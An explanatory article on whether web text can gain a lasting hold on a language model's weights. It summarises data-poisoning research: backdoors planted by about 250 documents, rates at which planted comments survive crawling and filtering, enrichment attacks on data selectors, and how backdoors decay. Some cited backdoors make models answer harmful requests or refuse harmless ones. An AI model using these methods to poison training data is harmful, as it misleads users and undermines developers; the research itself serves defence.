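# Whether text can be optimised to gain a lasting advantage in a language model's weights

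## How text changes a model's weights, and what a lasting advantage would mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of the information a model can provide about the world comes from its training corpus, the text a developer trains it on. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. A company, a government or a prankster might therefore write text in the hope that it enters the corpus and makes the trained model favour a particular answer, such as that one brand of kettle is the safest. Whether this can work, and for how long, depends on how training turns text into behaviour.

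### Tokens, weights and loss

Models handle text as tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Germany is", most of the probability should fall on "Berlin". To write a whole answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

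The weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that turn the input into probabilities. Training sets their values, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how. At every position in the corpus, the model produces its probabilities, and the training program looks up which token actually comes next. The program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 4.6 if p was 1%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, and Jurafsky and Martin note that these training algorithms have no way to enforce that the generated text is correct.

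*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the next part of the procedure as movement over a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a point and the loss is the height at that point. Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights gives the slope, and gradient descent moves the weights a short way downhill, which is called a gradient step. In practice, each step averages over a batch of many excerpts, and a training run takes many thousands of steps.

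A gradient step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that this lowers the probabilities of competing tokens even though the loss contains no separate penalty for them, because the probabilities must sum to one. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If a question has only two possible next tokens, A and B, and the model currently gives B probability q, a document that continues with B raises B's score in proportion to 1 − q. A document that continues with A lowers B's score in proportion to q, even if it never mentions B. Text therefore changes the scores more when the model gave it a low probability, and very little when the model already predicted it.

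### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to improve their handling of long documents.

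Post-training of the Olmo 3 models began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to instructions. The next stage was preference training, which shows the model pairs of replies and makes the accepted one more probable relative to the rejected one. The last was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a check. These stages use much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the first two stages, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. But every stage adjusts the weights that pretraining produced, so later training can change whatever a web page contributed.

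### Poisoned text and how researchers measure it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what the trained model does. Research has concentrated on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, usually a word or phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

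Someone selling a kettle instead wants the model to answer an ordinary question with a contested answer, meaning one that other text in the corpus contradicts. No trigger marks the question, and the planted text shares its context with everything else written on the subject. According to *DYNAMICQA* (2024), when a corpus holds several answers to a question about a fact that changes over time, the model should be expected to spread probability across competing answers instead of giving a single one high probability.

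The amount of text an attacker plants can be measured by the poisoning rate, which is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, or by the number of documents. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. They made up 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model, with 600 million weights, and 0.00016% for the largest, with 13 billion, so the same number of documents gave rates that differed by a factor of about twenty. The distinction matters to an outsider, who can choose how many pages to publish but can't control the size of the corpus.

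Studies also measure success in more than one way. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, as the study counts it. For a second backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured the percentage of outputs that changed language after the trigger. They scored the gibberish backdoor by perplexity, which *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) defines as the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 50 means that it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Because a rise in perplexity is not a percentage, it is not comparable with an attack success rate.

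### Scores that predict the effect of a text

An author outside the developer's company cannot inspect the model that will train on the text, so they usually substitute a proxy model that they can inspect. On the proxy, the author can compute a learned training signal, which is a score, computed or learned from the training process, that indicates how training on a text would change the model. One such score is an influence function, which estimates how the model's behaviour would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. Another is a metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's final score with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight on one document.

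Metagradients and influence functions are closely related. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) notes that over a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduces to the dot product of the training text's gradient and the target's gradient, which is a standard approximation to an influence function. A text therefore scores well if it moves the weights in the same direction as a step toward the target would. The paper used the metagradient as a reward to train a text generator to write text with a chosen effect on the model trained on it.

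Developers can also use this kind of score to decide which documents to keep, drop or repeat. They already routinely use experiments to guide selection. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, developed methods for optimising the choice of pretraining tokens, and used small models to make decisions about large ones. Small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, so the researchers first had to devise proxy metrics. An outside author would face the same difficulty. The author's score is useful only if it carries over from the proxy to the target and the developer's own selection does not remove the text.

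### A worked example: 250 documents against 10,000

Take an idealised corpus in which the same question appears 10,250 times in exactly the same context. In 10,000 documents the next token is A, and in 250 it is B. The formula for a model that fits such data perfectly is in Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*: the number of times the context occurs with a given next token, divided by the number of times the context occurs at all. For B this gives

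250 / (10,000 + 250) ≈ 2.4%.

The gradient steps lead to the same figure. The 250 documents push B's score up in proportion to 250 × (1 − q), and the 10,000 push it down in proportion to 10,000 × q. Training settles where these are equal, at q = 250/10,250. The author would need 10,000 documents to bring B level with A.

How often users would see B depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, B never appears. If it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, B appears about once in 41 answers.

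Now suppose the 250 documents contain a trigger just before the answer, and the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. Because the trigger is part of the context, the 10,000 documents drop out of the count, and B receives 250/250, or 100%. The number of documents and the poisoning rate are the same, but the effect has gone from nearly invisible to total, only because no other document gives a different answer after the trigger.

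The example assumes an identical context and a perfect fit. The first assumption almost never holds in real corpora, because people word a question differently and surround it with different text. Izzo observes that a string of twenty or more tokens is unlikely to occur more than once in a corpus unless it belongs to a longer duplicated passage. The counting formula gives no answer for a context that never occurred, so a model has to generalise from similar text. This can help an author, because one document may affect many phrasings of a question, but it can also hurt, because documents on related subjects affect the answer too. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoor by appending the trigger to passages held out of training, so it depended on generalisation to work.

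Izzo measured the fit on the Pythia models, a research family of 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data are public. He compared the models' distributions with the corpus's on roughly 84,000 strings, chosen to include short and long, rare and common ones. On 20% of them the two distributions were almost identical. On the rest they differed, sometimes completely. Among the worst-fitted tenth, the median string occurred only twice in the corpus. Instead of memorising such one-off continuations, the models spread their probability over many tokens. More surprisingly, the models also fitted badly on some strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, mostly those with a wide range of real continuations. A question with one dominant answer is easier to fit, so the 2.4% may not be far off for a context that recurs thousands of times. The Pythia models are far smaller than current commercial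 ones, though, and Izzo examined them before any post-training.

Other work suggests that the number of times a claim appears roughly determines how likely a model is to repeat it, but that the kind of text also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in the corpus, and that this pattern appears early in pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. With one, two or four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 50%, 33% or 20% of the probability. A model with 86 million weights gave it 56%, 45% and 36%, so scattered errors got less probability than their frequency would predict. When the errors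 all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage of the correct solution disappeared in nearly all of Krestnikov's set-ups, and 250 documents by one author with one message look more like a consistent rule than like scattered mistakes. Style seems to matter as well. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on invented biographies that contradicted one another preferred the more formal text.

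### Answers from the weights and answers from search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can reach users without changing any weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that text in the prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights. Vassilev, in a presentation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accordingly lists poisoning under training-time attacks and puts manipulation of a model in use in a separate class.

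People often confuse the two. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an invented article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write, and within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, though Claude did not. Schneier on Security discussed the episode under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The timing suggests that the systems found the article through search, because no developer pretrains a model on a new web page overnight. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model.

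Search-time influence may well matter more commercially than influence on the weights. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cited a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Such influence lasts only while the search tool finds the page and the model relies on it. An answer in the weights remains after the page has gone and appears even with search switched off, so switching search off is the simplest way to tell the two apart.

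### Four conditions for a lasting advantage

A text has a lasting advantage if the finished model gives the author's preferred answer more often than it would have done without the text, and still does so after further training. Four things have to happen:

1. The text enters the training corpus.
2. Training on it moves the weights towards the preferred answer.
3. That movement outweighs the effect of text which contradicts the answer.
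4. The effect survives later training.

Failure at any one of the four points defeats the attempt, and experiments seldom test them all together. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the corpus, which guaranteed entry, and they used a trigger, so the planted behaviour faced no competition. They measured how much text it takes to move the weights and, to some extent, whether the change survives. When they went on training on clean text, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor slowly fell. Someone promoting a contested answer has no such trigger and can reach the corpus only through the developer's crawlers and filters.

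## Whether a planted text reaches the training corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned material into a training corpus. The first exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content. When a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it can put new content at the listed addresses. For $60, the researchers could have replaced 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections of captioned pictures. The second exploits the periodic snapshots that Wikipedia publishes of its articles. Volunteers revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so someone could make an edit just before the program copied an article and leave moderators no time to remove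 it.

Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have since adopted integrity checks, which reveal whether a file has changed. More importantly, developers of language models rely mostly on text that neither route reaches. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, three widely used corpora, come from Common Crawl. This public archive stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't change the copies it already holds. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus of the Olmo 3 models.

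That figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied the rest of the web. Anyone can add text to pages they don't own by posting comments. The researchers' method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

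The chance that a planted comment reaches the training corpus depends on three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that the comment survives crawling and conversion to plain text, and that the developer's filters keep the page. Graf and colleagues used archived pages and posted nothing on live websites. They replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the published Dolma 3 tools.

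### Crawling and text extraction

Graf and colleagues found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. They used this figure as P(injectable), the probability that a stranger can add text to a page. It is probably too high, because many sites require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) let anyone comment without an account.

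An author can avoid this problem by publishing on their own site, but the crawler still has to visit. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced pages of false or meaningless text that opponents of AI serve to crawlers. They examined eight public addresses that served such pages and found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one had no record in the archive, and one assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archived copy was empty.

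Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. This helps someone planting a false claim, because the pages most likely to contradict it are also most likely to be missing from the corpus, unless the developer ignores the file or obtains the articles another way.

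An extractor then strips menus, code and other clutter from the page and leaves plain text. In the HalfLife test, 71.9% of the planted comments survived this step. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills by running a script, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that the extractor couldn't read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.

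### Deduplication

The web contains many copies of the same text, and developers remove most of them from training data. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, developers commonly use MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share.

A 100-word text contains 96 overlapping five-word sequences. If an author republishes it with five widely spaced words changed, each change breaks five sequences, so 71 of the 96 remain. The two versions contain 121 different sequences between them, so their overlap is 71/121, or 59%. With a cut-off of 75%, the program would keep both. A full paraphrase might share almost no sequences with the original. Comparing meanings instead of words would catch paraphrases, but it would also discard independent pages that report the same fact.

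Among the pages that Zhang and colleagues traced, one site reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 archived captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Another site generated different text for each address, and 495 of its 511 captures were distinct. Deduplication made no difference in the HalfLife test, where the program compared whole pages. A 37-word comment hardly changes the overlap between two long articles, so someone could post it word for word under both and deduplication would probably keep both copies.

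### Rules, perplexity and rewriting

Rule-based filters remove pages that look unlike ordinary prose, for instance because they are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. In the HalfLife test, 28.8% of pages passed these rules, and 40.4% of those then passed the checks for English. Graf and colleagues found that whether a page survived depended mostly on its other content and little on the planted comments. Pages with their original comments survived all the filters 7.2% of the time, and pages with planted ones 5.5%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

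Zhang and colleagues reproduced the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines and ran whole documents from Poison Fountain through them alongside real web pages. Poison Fountain is a service that generates fluent text with deliberate errors. Human annotators found a false claim, broken logic or a similar defect in 70% of a sample of its prose.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
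| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Unfiltered pages passed the filters less often than Poison Fountain text, partly because only 28% of them were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain prose that failed broke the same rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Real technical documentation broke that rule even more often. None of the pipelines removed Poison Fountain text for its errors. Zhang and colleagues also built pages of meaningless text from word statistics. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages when their paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't.

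A perplexity filter removes documents that a reference model predicts very poorly. It catches garbled characters and rare words inserted mid-sentence, which are typical of crude backdoors. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter accepted 3.4 percentage points fewer film reviews with a rare-word trigger than clean originals. The FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines, which have no such filter, accepted both at the same rate. A perplexity filter would do little against fluent false text. Poison Fountain prose had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb, so the reference model predicted the faulty text better than real web pages.

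Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes much of what a perplexity filter would catch. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, only 1.2% of the planted random-character passages survived. In another test, harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger attached to them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than its competitor survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against contested answers, which need no unusual wording.

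### Learned quality classifiers

Many developers also score documents with a trained classifier and keep only those that score highest. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned to identify educational text from ratings by Llama3-70B-Instruct, a language model, and it selected 1.3 trillion tokens (*SmolLM2*, 2025). According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples used to train the DCLM classifier were synthetic instructions with responses, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were random web pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) used another classifier, for which 190,000 of the 200,000 good examples were synthetic documents such as textbooks and blog posts.

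These classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles a clear explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct. When Zhang and colleagues applied the DCLM classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain prose scored above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average score than FineWeb, 1.21 against 1.14. Almost none of the prose survived the full DCLM pipeline, so the crude rules did more to keep it out than the classifier.

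A strict classifier can also make a planted text more prominent. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the top 10% of documents. If a planted document lands in that top tenth, its share of the corpus rises tenfold, because the filter removes the other 90% of documents.

Leaked exam questions may be an accidental example of this. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test for language models, have exact matches in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. The OLMo 2 data included text from DCLM, which contained a website that had published many of the test's electrical-engineering questions. The comparison can't isolate the classifier's effect, because the two corpora differed in other ways and some matches were generic questions that could appear anywhere. But *Gaperon*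 also found that some quality filters raise the proportion of leaked test material.

### DataRater

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) replace human ideas of quality with a learned training signal. A scoring network scores each document in a batch, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A language model takes two gradient steps on the weighted batch. The researchers then measure the model's loss on held-out documents and differentiate it back through both steps to get a metagradient, which they use to update the scoring network. Over many repetitions, the network learns to give high scores to documents that help the model predict the held-out text. To curate a corpus, the developer discards the lowest-scoring part of each batch.

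The method gave low scores to broken character encodings, scanning errors and irrelevant content. On poorly filtered corpora, it cut by up to 46.6% the computation needed to match an ordinary one-billion-weight model. It helped little on C4, which is already heavily filtered.

How the scoring network would treat a planted text is less clear. In these experiments, the held-out documents came from the same dataset as the training documents. A page that contradicts most of the dataset should make the model slightly worse at predicting the held-out text, and so score lower. But the contested answer may occupy ten tokens in a page of five hundred, and if the other 490 are good, ordinary prose, the page could still score well. If the author has already filled the dataset with the claim, it will appear in the held-out documents too, and the scoring network will learn to favour it. Calian and colleagues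 report training speed and benchmark accuracy, which don't show which of these effects would be larger.

### Writing text to score well

Two experiments tested whether writers can tailor a text to a developer's selection methods, with different results. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments, ran them through the Dolma 3 pipeline, and gave the results back to the model so it could improve the comments. Further rounds did not significantly increase the comments' survival.

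Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied fine-tuning data, which developers often buy or collect from outside suppliers. Their simulated supplier wrote several harmful responses to each instruction, scored them with a copy of the developer's selector, and submitted the one with the highest score. The researchers measured the result with an enrichment factor, which is the poisoned share of the selected data divided by the poisoned share of the original pool. If poisoned records make up a fraction r of the pool, and fractions S<sub>p</sub> of the poisoned and S<sub>c</sub> of the clean records clear the cut-off, the factor is

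E = S<sub>p</sub> / (r S<sub>p</sub> + (1 − r) S<sub>c</sub>).

Suppose 1% of the pool is poisoned, and 60% of the poisoned records but 10% of the clean ones clear the cut-off. Then E is 0.6/0.105, or about 5.7, and about 5.7% of the selected data are poisoned.

One of the payloads taught the model to refuse harmless requests. With IFD, a selector that favours difficult examples, choosing the best-scoring versions raised enrichment from 1.21 to 6.07, and the fine-tuned model's refusal rate rose from 0% to 94%. DEITA, which scores quality, concentrated false facts (enrichment 3.64) but not this payload (0.93). AlpaGasus, another quality selector, removed most of the false facts (0.20). No single selector was safe against every payload. Keeping only the records that two dissimilar selectors both ranked highly worked better. In a test with false facts, this cut enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67.

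The most likely reason for the different results is that the supplier wrote the whole record that the selector scored, while the commenter added only a few dozen words to someone else's page. Neither experiment tested an entire web page written to suit a pretraining classifier, which would be the natural approach for a company with its own website. The Poison Fountain scores suggest that such a page could do well, since that text scored higher than real pages without any reported tuning to the classifiers. Neither experiment involved DataRater.

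### Mixture weights

A document that passes every filter may still appear in training more or less often than others. Developers divide the corpus into sources and choose how much of each to use, and Calian and colleagues note that they usually tune these proportions by hand. The developers of *SmolLM2*, for example, settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. FineWeb-Edu contained 1.3 trillion tokens and the two together 5.1 trillion, which leaves 3.8 trillion for DCLM. The ratio of training passes per document is therefore

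(0.60 / 1.3) / (0.40 / 3.8) ≈ 4.4.

In that mixture, a page in FineWeb-Edu has more than four times the weight of a page in DCLM. An outsider can't choose the mixture weights, but can write the kind of text that developers tend to favour.

### How many texts an author would have to publish

The HalfLife estimate combines these steps, apart from mixture weights. Of the pages that passed the rules and the language checks, 47.1% also passed the quality classifier, so the filters together kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%. The probability of inclusion is then

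0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, an author who wants n documents in the corpus needs about n/p attempts. Graf and colleagues took n = 250 from the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt:

| Where the author tries to post | p | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
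| Any crawled page, succeeding only where no account is needed | 0.03% | about 820,000 |
| Only pages known to accept the comment | 4.0% | about 6,300 |

The second row assumes that pages with open comment forms pass the filters as often as other pages with comments. The third is the more realistic measure of effort, because a program can check for a comment form before it tries to post. For an author with a website, the survival rates of Poison Fountain prose give a comparable range. The author would need a crawler to collect about 490 pages for 250 to pass C4's filters, about 1,900 for FineWeb's and about 250,000 for DCLM's. All these figures are averages, but if each text passes or fails independently, publishing about a tenth more would give a 95% chance of reaching 250.

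Some evidence suggests that reproduced pipelines give realistic survival rates. Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls' worth of the released FineWeb corpus for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl had archived 36 of these pages in the two crawls. The reproduced pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would survive, and the researchers found one in FineWeb.

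The HalfLife figures don't account for spam filters and moderators deleting the comment before the crawler arrives, or for the crawler never returning to the page. They also come from a single pipeline, and commercial developers don't publish theirs. The target of 250 is doubtful too. A comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

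Graf and colleagues tested whether short texts of this kind can influence a model. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on Dolma 3 web pages mixed with claims that favoured one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without the claims. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank this 11-point gap to about 2 points. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or about 10,000 comments. Getting that many through the Dolma 3 pipeline would take around 260,000 successful posts.

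## How many poisoned documents it takes

The target of 250 documents comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work on pretraining had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would have to plant more documents to poison a larger model, because developers train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew.

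### Seventy-two models and a gibberish backdoor

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus, which made 12 combinations of model size and document count. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which added 12 more combinations. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

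Each model then continued 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of 50 as success. One hundred documents failed at every model size, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. According to Anthropic's charts, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others. In the three larger models, using 500 documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training but did not make it stronger.

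The charts also show that the models learned the backdoor abruptly. The two largest showed almost no effect until they had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity after the trigger rose steeply. The same rise came after roughly 100 to 200 documents in the 2-billion-weight model and 150 to 250 in the smallest, so the runs with 100 documents probably ended just before it. The number of documents needed also varied slightly with model size, but contrary to the old assumption, the smallest model needed the most.

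For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the same corpus would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

| Model weights | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
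| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Model size and corpus size grow together in the main comparison, so if extra clean text weakened the backdoor and extra weights strengthened it, the two effects could cancel out. The runs on half and twice the usual text separate these effects. When the researchers trained the 600-million-weight model on about 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, the jump came after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. The 2-billion-weight model gave a similar result. A fourfold change in the amount of clean text made no clear difference at a fixed model size.

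### Language switching on Pythia

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, because the model's output only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific change, a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. A backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests would have been closer to a real threat, but a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text anyway, so the researchers could not have measured the backdoor's effect until after safety training.

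To save computation, the researchers resumed pretraining from a half-trained copy of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, with poisoned examples mixed in. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often such batches occurred. Copies of the model trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

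The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference either. The researchers started from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The attack reached a high success rate on all three copies after four batches. On eight standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the poisoned models' scores were all within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

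### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, with smaller numbers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests if the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. An automated search for an equation that fits the results gave

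attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n<sup>−(0.86<sup>β</sup>)</sup>,

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. Making the dataset a hundred times larger therefore adds about three examples to the attacker's task. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the formula is no guide to much larger datasets.

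They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service, using the language-switching backdoor. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took 50 to 90 poisoned ones to push the success rate above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step moves the weights. When the researchers lowered the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 on a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An attacker can't see this setting, so they can't work out in advance how many poisoned examples they need, even if that number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

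In the Llama tests, the poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. A block of 100 or more at the end also worked with a constant learning rate, but failed when the rate fell steadily over the run, because the final steps were too small to teach the model much.

### Decay under further training

None of these counts guarantees a lasting backdoor. After poisoning Pythia until the language switch worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

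In another test, they poisoned an almost fully trained copy of Pythia with five batches and then completed its original training schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. Clean training thus weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise, and therefore harder to discover by accident.

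Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour needed far less data. To imitate safety training against that behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. One hundred such examples cut the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost nothing in Pythia. A developer who didn't know that the backdoor involved German would have no particular reason to include such examples.

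### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Before this work, the debate was mostly about model size. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, with 100 poisoned examples that taught it to judge any text containing a chosen name as positive. The version with 3 billion weights misjudged negative texts more than twice as often as the version with 770 million. But when the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared, the largest version, with 11 billion weights, had the smallest drop in scores, an average of 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest version.

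In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples were harmful in one dataset and politically biased in another, and in the third they taught the model to write insecure code only in a certain year. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, but Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The results for the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, were suggestive but inconclusive.

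Both studies kept the dataset at about the same size in these comparisons, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data changed together, and the results don't show which was responsible. The larger models also got no more clean data than the smaller ones, though they would in real pretraining. The two studies do suggest that a larger model often learns more from each poisoned example, with exceptions that nobody has fully explained.

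### Why the count stays nearly constant

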